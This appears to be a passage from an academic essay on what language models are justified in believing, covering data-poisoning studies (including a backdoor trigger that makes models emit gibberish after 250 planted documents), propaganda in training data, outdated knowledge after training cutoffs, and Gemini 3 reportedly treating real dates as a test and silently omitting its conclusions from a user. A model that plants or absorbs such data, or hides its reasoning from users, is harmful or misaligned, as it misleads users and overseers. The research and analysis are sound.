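But the rate of ambiguous answers is a poor measure of uncertainty. It includes any reply that matches neither version, and a model with a credence of 0.55 can still give a clear answer. The score gaps are more informative. They varied widely from fact to fact, with standard deviations of roughly 3 to 6, so the models probably favoured one version strongly in many cases.

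Across all the facts, the share of false answers roughly matched the share of false text. With 10% false text, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 8% false answers and 64% correct ones, so 11% of its clear answers were false. With 50% false text, the figure is between 39 and 47% across the four models, assuming that about 30% of answers were ambiguous. A model trained on the 50% text could produce this pattern by assigning every claim a probability of 0.5, or by assigning a probability of 1 to the truth for about half the facts and to a falsehood for the rest. The first model's average Brier score would be 0.25, and the second's would be 0.5, which is worse. The score gaps suggest that the real models were closer to the second.

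An even mixture of true and false reports supports a credence of 0.5 only if the model started at 0.5, and these models didn't. If a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for Paris over Marseille as the capital of France, equal numbers of equally reliable reports on each side cancel out, and the odds should stay at 1,000 to 1. So for well-known facts, the models should not have switched to the falsehood or become unsure in response to the 50% mixture.

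The 90% mixture is less clear. Suppose 700 documents discuss a fact and 630 of them give the false version. If the writers were independent, and each was right only 51% of the time, the 560 extra false reports would still multiply the odds for the falsehood by over a billion. The variety of styles made the writers look independent, so a reader might reasonably change her mind about gold. She would have less excuse for believing another planted falsehood, that 5 × 6 is 25, because she could work out the answer herself.

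The models' preferences often flipped suddenly after long stretches without change. A sudden flip isn't irrational in itself, because even odds that shift steadily towards a falsehood pass 1 to 1 at a single moment. The order of the documents is a bigger problem. Under Bayes' theorem, each document multiplies the odds by the same factor whether it comes first or last, but training changes weights that earlier text has shaped, so recent text can override older text that supports the truth better. This is especially likely when an experiment trains a model only on the disputed facts.

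Poisoning also damages more than a model's beliefs. The poisoned models did much worse on a test of commonsense reasoning, while further training on clean text had only a modest effect on scores. After long training, the poisoned models' explanations of the false answers broke down into repeated phrases.

### What does a poisoned model believe?

A poisoned model sometimes seems to retain the true answer. When Churina and colleagues asked which animal runs fastest, one model's intermediate layers favoured "cheetah" until about three-quarters of the way through the network, and only the last layers switched to "tiger". But the middle layers favoured neither answer on average across all the facts, so the cheetah example is weak evidence that poisoned models generally retain the truth.

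Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, looked at whether models act on the falsehoods they state. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 for each chosen country, and trained copies of those models on true statements. In direct tests, the poisoned models preferred the false capital to the true one 95.8 to 100% of the time.

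Each model then played a game that depended on the same facts. A fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight cities using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. The poisoned models led the rule to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the copies did.

Part of the difference comes from the rule, which tolerates mistakes. Four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the false one normally wins only if at least three of those answers favour it. In the smallest model, an answer of this kind favoured the false capital about 42% of the time, compared with about 28% in its truthfully trained copies. If *q* is this share and the four answers are independent, the false capital gets at least three of them with probability

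$$4q^3(1-q) + q^4$$

This gives about 21% for the poisoned model and 7% for the copies, very close to the 21.3% and 6.9% that Tian and Rizoiu report. So a model that sides with the falsehood in 42% of its answers picks it in only about 21% of games. The 42% is still far below the 100% that the same model reached in direct tests.

Poisoning also caused mistakes that looked unrelated to the planted claims. Gemma 2 9B picked the false capital 10.3 points more often than its copies, but its accuracy fell by 26.4 points, from 88.1% to 61.7%. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, all of them together may best fit a third city.

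No single credence in Berlin explains both these models' direct answers and their results in the game. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for a belief-like state include coherence and use, so it doesn't fit well to say either that the models believe in Berlin but fail to apply the belief, or that they believe in Paris and merely recite Berlin. The direct tests closely resembled the training sentences, so they may mostly show how well the models had learned those sentences.

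The direct answers are less justified than the answers in the game under the evidence standard. The training text for two of the models also included 465 true statements about each country. For France, 1,000 of the 1,465 statements name Berlin, so preferring Berlin is right for predicting the next such statement. But preferring it as an opinion about France ignores what the model learned in pretraining and treats repetition of just five sentence patterns as support.

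Correcting a model's direct answers doesn't always correct its other answers. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true statements with false ones and later trained the poisoned models on the truth. The models then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below chance. Models that had never seen the falsehoods reached 88.4% after the same correction. The poisoned models' yes-or-no answers had become nearly random. They rarely picked the old false capital, so they hadn't kept a hidden belief in it. When the false statements had appeared beside true ones, the models kept most of their accuracy after correction. A tester who asked only direct questions would have passed the models in both experiments.

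### A story without its number

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales, Australia, had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that season's bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from the posts, which made up less than 2% of the training text, and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires.

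The model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure 183, and the others gave different numbers, such as 13 or 133. In a further test with rewritten passages, those containing the phrase "arrests for arson" led to arrest claims in 58.3% of answers even when they gave the correct figure of 24. Passages that described charges led to no arrest claims, even when they gave 183. The experiments are small, and the first result varied from 2 to 8 answers out of 12 between training runs, but the wording had an effect in every run.

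Such a model can coherently have a high credence that police arrested many arsonists and a low credence that they arrested exactly 183. The exact claim entails the vaguer one, so coherence only requires the model to be at least as confident of the vaguer one. A tester who asks only about the number will underestimate how much of the story the model accepts.

The story is false by the truth standard, whichever number goes with it. The evidence standard gives a mixed verdict. Someone who knew only the posts would have good reason to believe that mass arrests had happened, though nothing in the posts supports a figure of 13. But the training text also included true passages saying that 183 people had faced a broader kind of legal action, which should have raised some doubt. When the prompt explained the legal categories, the arrest claims disappeared from all 12 answers, so the model could evidently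 use the distinction when given it.

### A few documents against many

The best-known figure in poisoning research, 250 documents, comes from an experiment on behavior rather than beliefs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents planted to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

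Gibberish is neither true nor false, so these models had no false belief to assess. They predicted text correctly given their training data, in which gibberish followed the trigger phrase and ordinary text presumably never contained it. That may also be why extra clean text did not protect the models, since none of it contradicted the pattern.

Honest text contradicts a false claim about vaccines, so 250 documents is a poor estimate of how many it takes to create a false belief. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a false claim through further training.

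*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question of belief. The researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation, and models trained on the result were more likely to repeat medical errors. They also report, in a passage quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*, that 2,000 articles with vaccine misinformation caused a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The data contained, on average, well over 200,000 mentions of each of the 60 medical topics they considered, according to the news report *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*.

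Not every mention bears on the disputed claims, but the data as a whole almost certainly still supported the truth about vaccines. So the models gave the planted articles too much weight, though it is hard to tell how much from the rise in harmful answers. A model that gave each false claim a probability of 0.01, and sampled its answers at that rate, would state each one about once in a hundred answers without believing any of them. Another model might firmly believe a few falsehoods and reject the rest. Both could produce the same number of harmful answers, but the second would be far worse by the evidence standard.

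### Propaganda in training data

Text written to influence people can also distort a model's beliefs. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, closely matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that named certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries in pretraining data.

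Waight and colleagues trained a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on scripted Chinese news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects.

Waight and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 political questions about China in both Chinese and English. Human raters found the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of pairs, but showed no such preference when the questions weren't about China. Newer models showed a similar difference between the languages. The researchers acknowledge that Chinese text might be more favourable to China in general, so these comparisons alone don't show that propaganda is responsible.

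A favourable answer isn't necessarily false, so the truth standard needs more specific claims to judge. The evidence standard is more useful here. Many of the 3.1 million matching documents copy the same scripts, so they are much weaker evidence than 3.1 million independent reports would be. Censorship also creates a selection effect by removing text that would have disagreed.

A model's training data might not reveal any of this. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and the people who copied the others may have believed them, like Radha's neighbours. But shared wording is a sign of copying, and a model can learn the wording. Commercial models completed between 3% and almost 10% of phrases distinctive of state media when given the first half. If a model has memorized such phrases and still treats them as the opinions of many independent writers, its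 beliefs are less excusable than Vicki's, because her deceiver left no clues.

The difference between languages is also hard to defend, because a model has the same training data whichever language the user writes in. If its answers in Chinese and English express different credences in the same claim, at least one of those credences probably fits the data poorly. Even if both are reasonable given the data, a change of language is no reason to switch between them.

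In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of biased text under more controlled conditions. They pretrained small models on web text that included a small amount of text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of test cases, up from 52.5%. With a hundred times as much planted text, this rose only to 71.5%.

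Training the models to follow instructions, using text with no planted content, removed most of this effect. The preference fell to 53.6% in the model with the least planted text and 54.0% in the one with the most, compared with 51.3% in a clean model. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect.

The initial shift may have been a fairly reasonable response to misleading evidence, since ordinary web text probably contains little about which company pilots prefer. Losing it is harder to justify, because the later training presumably contained no new evidence about aircraft manufacturers. A model can therefore get closer to the truth without having responded to evidence any better.

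### Bad data or bad weighing?

Reliabilists can separate unreliability caused by misleading data from unreliability caused by weighing the data poorly. The earlier formula for reliability, *r* = *ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*, still applies, but *h* is now the share of claims on which the data as a whole supports the truth.

Suppose a model's data supports the truth about all of 1,000 claims, and the model is right about 98% of them. A poisoner then targets 100 of the claims. For 50 of these, her documents replace all the honest ones, so *h*, the share of claims where the data supports the truth, falls to 0.95. For the other 50, honest documents still outweigh hers. If the model weighs them properly, *a*, its accuracy where the data supports the truth, stays at 0.98. With *b*, its accuracy on the remaining claims, at 0.01, its overall accuracy *r* falls to about 0.93. If the model instead believes her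 documents on all 50 contested claims, *a* falls to about 0.93 and *r* to about 0.88.

Removing the planted documents would fix both problems in this example. But the fall in *a* also shows a weakness in how the model learns, and honest mistakes could trigger the same weakness even when no one is poisoning the data.

Reliabilists still have to choose which process to assess, and defining it too broadly can hide poisoning. The poisoned models in Alber and colleagues' study did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. If we judge a poisoned model's false belief about vaccines by the model's general reliability on medical questions, the belief could therefore count as justified. Because a poisoner picks her targets, it makes more sense to measure reliability on the subjects she might have chosen.

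A poisoned model's answers can also depend on the form of the question. Tian and Rizoiu's poisoned Qwen3.5 9B preferred the false capital in 99.6% of direct tests, but its yes-or-no answers led to the right city in 96.1% of games. A reliabilist would have to treat completing a sentence and answering a set of questions as different processes, even though both use the same weights.

An experiment could show more directly how well a model weighs its data. A researcher would train several models on the same number of planted documents supporting a false claim, but vary the amount of honest text about that claim. If the models weigh evidence well, more independent honest reports should make them less likely to believe the claim, while copies of those reports or text on other subjects should make little difference. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text in this way, but no honest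 document contradicts the pattern they planted.

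## How should beliefs that have gone out of date be judged?

A model trained on accurate documents can also have a false belief if the facts later change. Suppose every article in its training data correctly names Marsh as the mayor of a certain town. Two months after the knowledge cutoff, Marsh loses an election to Doyle. A year later a user asks who the mayor is, and the model answers "Marsh".

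### Claims that expire

The articles support two claims that are easy to confuse. The dated claim, "Marsh was mayor in 2025", stays true however long people use the model. The present-tense claim, "Marsh is mayor", was true when journalists wrote it and became false when Doyle took over. The model's data supports the dated claim as well as it ever did, but it supports the present-tense claim only to the extent that the model has reason to think nothing has changed since.

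*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tests models on provisions of German law that changed after the models' training cutoffs. The right version of a provision depends on the date of the facts in each case, so a model that remembers the old version still knows something true and useful. It makes a mistake if it applies that version to facts from after the change.

Models don't reliably retain the dated truths either. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models were far less accurate when asked what a medical guideline from a particular earlier year recommended than when asked about the newest guideline. Such a model has the opposite problem to the one that names Marsh, because its errors are about what used to be true.

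Advice can also contain implicit claims about the present. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds and expressed no doubt, although the European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024. The question didn't mention a date or otherwise indicate that the answer might have changed.

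Giving a model documents to read doesn't remove the problem, because documents go out of date too. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes work by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents led a model to abandon correct answers. Larger models did better if the prompt stated when the old evidence stopped applying.

### How much confidence should remain?

Suppose that people use a model between 6 and 30 months after its cutoff, spread evenly over that period, so the expected gap is 18 months. Suppose also that the mayor's office changes hands with probability 0.2 a year. If the model can't tell the date, its credence that Marsh is still mayor should be about

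$$0.8^{1.5} \approx 0.72$$

(Strictly, one should average $0.8^t$ over every gap *t* from half a year to two and a half years. That also gives 0.72.)

A model that assumes no time has passed will be nearly certain that Marsh still holds the office. It does badly by the truth standard, with an average Brier score of about 0.28 over many such offices, compared with 0.20 for a model that gives each claim a probability of 0.72. It also fails the evidence standard if its training data shows how people use models, as any recent model's data surely does. The web is full of release announcements, lists of cutoffs and complaints about out-of-date chatbots, so a model trained on it has good reason to expect questions from after its data ends.

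If the prompt gives the date, the model's credence that Marsh is still mayor should be 0.89 six months after the cutoff and 0.57 after thirty months. Using the date lowers the average Brier score only from 0.20 to 0.19. A search for the current mayor would bring it close to zero.

Assuming a constant rate of change is crude. If Marsh began a four-year term just before the cutoff, she is probably still in office thirty months later. If her term instead ends twelve months after the cutoff, three-quarters of the questions will come after the election. If sitting mayors win half the time, the model's credence that she is still mayor should be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.63. A model that knows the electoral calendar should use it, and a model that discounted its beliefs about Marsh's job and the capital of France at the same rate would be following its evidence badly.

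The model need not refuse to answer, because Marsh, at 0.72, is still the best guess. But to fit the evidence, it should say that Marsh was mayor in 2025 and may have left office since.

### When silence means nothing

In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) quotes ChatGPT's reply, which began "That didn't happen." The version *Wired* used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that ChatGPT went on to blame the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media, while Claude and Google's chatbot handled the question properly.

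ChatGPT's training data contained no report of the capture, but it would have contained none whether or not the capture took place. By Bayes' theorem, the lack of reports should not have changed the model's credence. A training cutoff has the same effect as the filter that removes every mention of a laboratory accident, except that developers usually announce the cutoff. The model could reasonably have started with a low credence, because countries rarely capture foreign presidents and false rumours circulate, but the lack of reports did not justify a flat denial.

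The chatbot Perplexity made a similar mistake. It said that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025", which was true, but it also said that no credible reporting supported the user's premise, which doesn't follow from the first claim.

*Wired* said such answers were to be expected, given the cutoffs. The Tow Center, a research centre that works with CJR, disagreed. It asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the attack, and the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI probably hadn't retrained the underlying model in that time, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Goldman's theory leads to the same diagnosis, because a web search was available and would have led the chatbot to drop its belief.

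### Where does the data end?

A model needs some idea of when its data stops in order to discount its present-tense beliefs. The cutoff date its developer reports is only a rough guide. *Dated Data* (2024) introduced the term *effective cutoff* for the date at which a model's knowledge of a particular source ends, and found that this often differed drastically from the reported date. One cause was that new web crawls contain a lot of old text, and another was trouble with deduplication, the removal of repeated documents. A model with a reported cutoff in 2023 might therefore answer a tax question with the rules from 2022.

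Pęzik and colleagues estimated cutoffs from the outside. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then checked these by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably in advance, such as the date of an actor's death. The same model marked each answer from 0 to 2. They put the marks in order of the events' dates and used an algorithm to find sudden drops. Here are some of their results for models of that year:

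| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Drops in accuracy | Questions declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

Claude Sonnet 4's average mark fell from 1.25 to 0.93 at the first drop and to 0.05 at the second, so its knowledge became sparser almost two years before it ran out. GPT-OSS-120B's only drop came ten months before its stated cutoff. Adding ten months to every gap in the mayor example would lower the right credence from 0.72 to about 0.6.

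The last column is directly relevant to the evidence standard. Each model had instructions to write "I don't know" if it didn't know, which is nearly always the right reply to a question about an unpredictable event after the cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B gave this or a similarly evasive reply to fewer than a third of the later questions.

Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable. Grok-4 gave November 2023, although it answered questions about the following year very well. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. These answers fail the evidence standard, because a model that can describe an event from October 2024 has conclusive evidence that its data reaches at least that far.

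### What year does a model think it is?

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, looked for a model's idea of the present in two places. One was its grammar. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model continues with "was" or "were", and for a year far enough ahead it prefers "is", "are" or "will". The first year at which the past tense loses is the model's implied current year. In 13 purely pretrained models, it was off from the training cutoff by about ten months on average. The other method was to ask for the year, or for a story that began with it.

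Pretraining determines the year implied by a model's grammar, which closely matches counts of how often each year occurs with each tense in the training text. The year the model states depends on fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the OLMo 2 models' answers averaged between 2011 and 2016, although their data ran to 2023. The most frequent year in that data was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second, presumably because people keep writing about a year long after it ends. After fine-tuning, both models consistently said 2023. When van Adrichem and colleagues added a fixed number to every year in the fine-tuning data, the stated year moved by almost exactly that number.

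Both measures ended up within about a year of the cutoff. An estimate that allowed for the months between a model's training and its use would usually be later, so models seem to take the current year from their training text without adjusting for when they are likely to be used.

Telling a model the date only partly fixes this. A small OLMo model trained with dated system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) repeated the given year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its grammar matched the year in only 1.7% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B stated the year correctly every time, and its grammar matched the year in 53.3% of cases, the highest rate among the models tested.

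If a model says that the year is 2041 and still writes about 2030 as the future, its outputs conflict. The conflict is easier to excuse in a purely pretrained model. People wrote all its training text before the cutoff, so putting 2030 in the future correctly predicts how such text continues. This justification doesn't apply to a chatbot that has just been given today's date.

### A model from 1930

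Some researchers make models that are out of date on purpose. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Talkie has almost no evidence about how people use language models, since its books and newspapers predate them by decades. If it said Herbert Hoover *is* president of the United States, it would be wrong by almost a century, but much less unreasonable than a 2026 model that assumed the current date was its training cutoff.

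The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie predicted a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The answer also included warnings of "smouldering animosities" in Europe and possible clashes between China and Japan. On the evidence of 1930, that was a respectable answer, and plenty of informed people would have given it. Talkie also predicted that Europe would have a billion inhabitants by 2026, which is too high but would have required growth of only about 0.7% a year from roughly 500 million.

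Its prediction that steamships would link London and New York in ten days is much worse. By 1930, the fastest liners were crossing the Atlantic in under five days. Ten days was a good time in the 1850s, so Talkie may have picked up a present-tense claim that went out of date well before its cutoff. A corpus spanning many decades contains many such claims, and a model that follows frequency will mix claims from different periods.

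Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Introducing talkie*, asked the model for an SVG, a computer image format, of a pelican riding a bicycle. Talkie replied that one "was generated in 1860". The reasonable response to an unknown abbreviation is to admit not knowing it, and nothing in Talkie's training data supported the date, so gaps in that data don't excuse the answer. Talkie's chatbot training may have contributed, since it rewarded following instructions, as judged by a modern Claude model.

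Levine and colleagues also measured how much later events surprised Talkie, using nearly 5,000 short descriptions from a *New York Times* feature. The measure is the number of bits per byte:

$$\text{surprise} = -\frac{\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

An increase in surprise of 0.1 bits per byte means that a 100-byte description is about a thousand times less probable. Surprise rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise in Talkie and other historical models on a different set of events, but none in a modern Llama model.

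High surprise isn't a fault by the evidence standard, since a careful reader in 1930 *should* have been astonished by the moon landing. The measure depends on wording as well as content, so unfamiliar names may raise it, as may the year at the end of the description in Luo and colleagues' version. Testing whether Talkie's expectations were reasonable would require giving it many possible events, including plenty that never happened, and checking whether those it rated as likely happened more often.

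Some later information also leaked into Talkie's training data, for instance through modern introductions to old books and wrong dates in library records. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues found that Talkie could produce something informative about only 0.9% of 1,025 later events, and it never gave the right year as well. But it produced something informative about only 53.3% of the earlier events, so its data may contain more leaks than it can recall.

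These leaks make the forecast about the war harder to defend. Text written before 1931 couldn't mention a war that began in 1939, so the lack of any mention there isn't evidence against one. The model should therefore have given a lot of weight to even a few credible accounts of that war, however many older documents it was trained on. Those accounts were also evidence that the current year was later than 1930.

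Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. By the truth standard, a model that believes the theory does well however it came to believe it. But the test is interesting only if the model works out the theory from the evidence available in 1911, and a single astronomy journal from 1920 in the training data could spoil it. Luo and colleagues found such a leak in their own model, which was trained on text up to 1913 but had still learned of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the leak to a long-running publication that the library's records had dated by its first year.

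Failing Hassabis's test wouldn't make a model unreasonable. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 had much the same evidence and didn't find the theory. Weighing the hypotheses one has thought of is a different skill from thinking of new ones, and the evidence standard mostly assesses the first.

### Gemini 3 and the date

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives its cutoff as January 2025, ten months earlier. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who tried it a day early and found that it would not accept that the year was 2025. When he showed it articles and pictures as proof, it replied that he had faked them with AI and listed supposed giveaways. He later realised that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model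 searched the web and accepted the date.

Gemini's first doubts in that conversation are fairly easy to defend. Karpathy suspected that the system prompt was stale, in which case it may have given the model an older date. All the articles also came through one user, who could have forged them all, so they were much weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports. Search results don't depend on the user, and Gemini was right to give them more weight.

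Other cases in the review are worse. Alice Blair asked Gemini to edit a newsletter about recent AI events. The system prompt correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025, but Gemini decided in its reasoning that the newsletter was fiction set in the future and that OpenAI's GPT-5 didn't exist. It then returned its edits without mentioning this, so she could have corrected it only by reading the reasoning. Another user found that Gemini sometimes doubted even the results of its own web searches. Blair also reports that it often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99%, and that searching to check often made it more suspicious.

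Blair's explanation is that Google trained Gemini on too many artificial test scenarios. This suggests a defence of Gemini, because if most of the situations a model was trained on were invented, it has grounds to suspect that the next one is too.

The defence is partly right. Suppose that nine in ten of the scenarios a model has seen were artificial, so the prior odds that this one is artificial are 9 to 1. Suppose also that the dates in artificial scenarios are spread evenly over ten years, while those in real conversations are spread evenly between 6 and 30 months after the cutoff. A given month in that later period then has a probability of 1/120 in an artificial scenario and 1/24 in a real one. If November 2025 falls in that period, seeing it divides the odds by five, to 1.8 to 1, which is a credence of 0.64 that the scenario is artificial. The model can still be suspicious, but it should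 be less suspicious than it was before it saw the date.

The starting odds that a scenario is invented are also doubtful, because of the same selection effect. Developers choose what a model sees in training, so the share of invented scenarios there is poor evidence of their share among all the prompts the model will ever receive. For a popular chatbot, real conversations presumably far outnumber the training scenarios. Gemini's suspicion therefore looks more like a habit that training rewarded than a conclusion from a fair sample.

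A further difficulty is that a rational believer can't expect a search to raise her suspicion of simulation on average. If finding accurate news from 2025 is evidence of simulation, then finding no such news must be evidence against it, and it is hard to see why it would be.

Some resistance to prompts is useful. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, such as by claiming that crabs have never existed. Gemini's data contains overwhelming evidence that crabs exist, but no evidence that November 2025 would never arrive, so it doesn't support rejecting a prompt that gives that date.

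Even if a model was right to think it was being tested, it would have had no reason to think the year was 2024, because developers, like users, question a model after its training data has been collected. In Blair's example, Gemini placed the real world in 2023 or 2024, before its own stated cutoff. Gemini may well have known less about the months just before its cutoff, but that would only be a reason to expect the present to be later than its data suggests.

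An older case also counts against the defence. In April 2025 a user of Gemini 2.5 posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's developer forum. The model had noticed dates from 2025 and blamed them on a fault in the user's system clock. When the user asked, it apologised and then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away. It did not mention tests or simulations. Gemini 2.5 apparently started with a fixed idea of the year and explained away whatever didn't fit, and Gemini 3 may have done the same with a more elaborate explanation.

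## What should a model believe if its data may have been altered?

Gemini 3 was wrong to treat good evidence about the date as part of a test, but a model that never doubted its evidence would also make mistakes. A recent model was presumably trained on text about poisoned datasets and implanted falsehoods, so it has some reason to think its own training text contains both. Philosophers call this *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about whether one can trust one's own evidence or reasoning. A news report about data poisoning seems to affect how confident the model should be that our bridge opened in 1974, even though the report doesn't mention the bridge.

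### What a suspicion costs

Recall that three independent documents, each right 80% of the time, support 1974 to degree 0.985 when 1974 and 1979 are the only options and start out equally likely. Now add a probability *t* that someone planted all three documents and would have made them say 1974 whatever the truth. The evidential support for 1974 is then

$$e = \frac{(1-t)\,0.8^3 + t}{(1-t)(0.8^3 + 0.2^3) + 2t}$$

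The support for 1974 falls to about 0.97 if *t* is 0.01, to 0.84 if *t* is 0.1, and to 0.60 if *t* is 0.5. It never falls below 0.5, because a planter who would say 1974 whether or not it was true provides no evidence either way. If the planter wrote only falsehoods, the claim would be evidence against 1974, and a *t* of 0.5 would cut the support to 0.34.

Suspicion also changes what agreement is worth. If *t* is 0.1 and ten documents all say 1974, the support is only 0.66, less than for three. Ten honest writers who are each right 80% of the time would all get the year right only about 11% of the time, so unanimity starts to look like the work of one person. If seven of the ten said 1974 and three said 1979, the model could rule out a planter who makes every document agree, and the support would be 0.996. (A cleverer planter would include some dissent.)

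The model can do these calculations without distrusting its own reasoning. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, explains why that matters with the example of a scientist who expects an instrument reading on Monday that would strongly support a hypothesis. If he learns that a power surge miscalibrated the instrument, the reading no longer supports the hypothesis, and he could have worked out on Sunday that a surge would have this effect. Suppose he learns instead that someone slipped him a drug that distorts people's judgement of explanations. On Sunday he would have said that the reading supports the hypothesis whether or not anyone drugs him. But once he knows about the drug on Monday, he shouldn't be confident in the hypothesis.

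Planted documents are like the power surge, and a model can allow for them as it would for any unreliable source. But training data also shapes how a model weighs documents, so tampering can also act like the drug. A model that suspects this can't simply calculate *e* and trust the result.

### Where does the suspicion come from?

A sensible *t* depends on the subject. Few people have a motive to falsify a bridge's opening year, but governments have a motive to shape what people write about their leaders, as Waight and colleagues' figures on Chinese state media suggest. However, a model also learns such figures from its training data, and someone who can plant documents about bridges can also plant them about how common tampering is.

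Suppose a document warns that nine in ten of the model's documents are planted. If the warning is true, it is probably planted itself, but the model can still use Bayes' theorem to decide how much to believe it. Say the model starts with a credence of 0.1 that the claim is true and 0.9 that no documents were planted, and honest writers get this question right 80% of the time. If planters never write such warnings, the chance that a document contains one is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Reading the warning should therefore lower the model's credence in the claim to about 0.04. If planters always write such warnings, perhaps to make models distrust good sources, the credence should rise to about 0.35.

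A warning about the rules of evidence is harder to handle. In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum imagines a rule that we should believe testimony, and a person who hears testimony that nobody should. If she follows the rule, she acquires a belief that implies she shouldn't hold it. He concludes that such rules must have an exception, so that testimony never justifies a false belief about what rationality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a similar problem, in which a person doubts the principle that she should take doubts seriously. Adam Elga exempts that principle from doubt, while Christensen thinks she should keep following it even when she rationally doubts it.

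The model could still doubt every number in the calculation, including the 80%, since it learned them all from text. How far such doubt should go depends on what justifies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Katia Vavova and Christensen both distinguish between having to give up a belief unless one has independent reason to trust it and having to give it up only if one has independent reason to think it mistaken. The first requirement would leave a model with almost no beliefs, because hardly any of its information is independent of its training. The second lets it keep most of its beliefs, since knowing that some people poison some datasets is only a weak reason to think any particular belief is false.

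Elga adds that someone who sets aside all her moral beliefs has no basis left for judging them unreliable. The same is true of a model that sets aside everything it has read, including what it has read about poisoning. This is a good reply to total doubt, but it is weak against large partial doubts, because a model could use reliable knowledge of computing to conclude that most of its political information was planted. A model with such doubts should look for evidence from outside its training, such as a search result, when it can.

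### What if the warning is wrong?

Suppose a model receives a credible but mistaken warning. Its documents are unaltered and it weighed them well, but an evaluator with a good track record tells it that its reasoning about dates is usually faulty.

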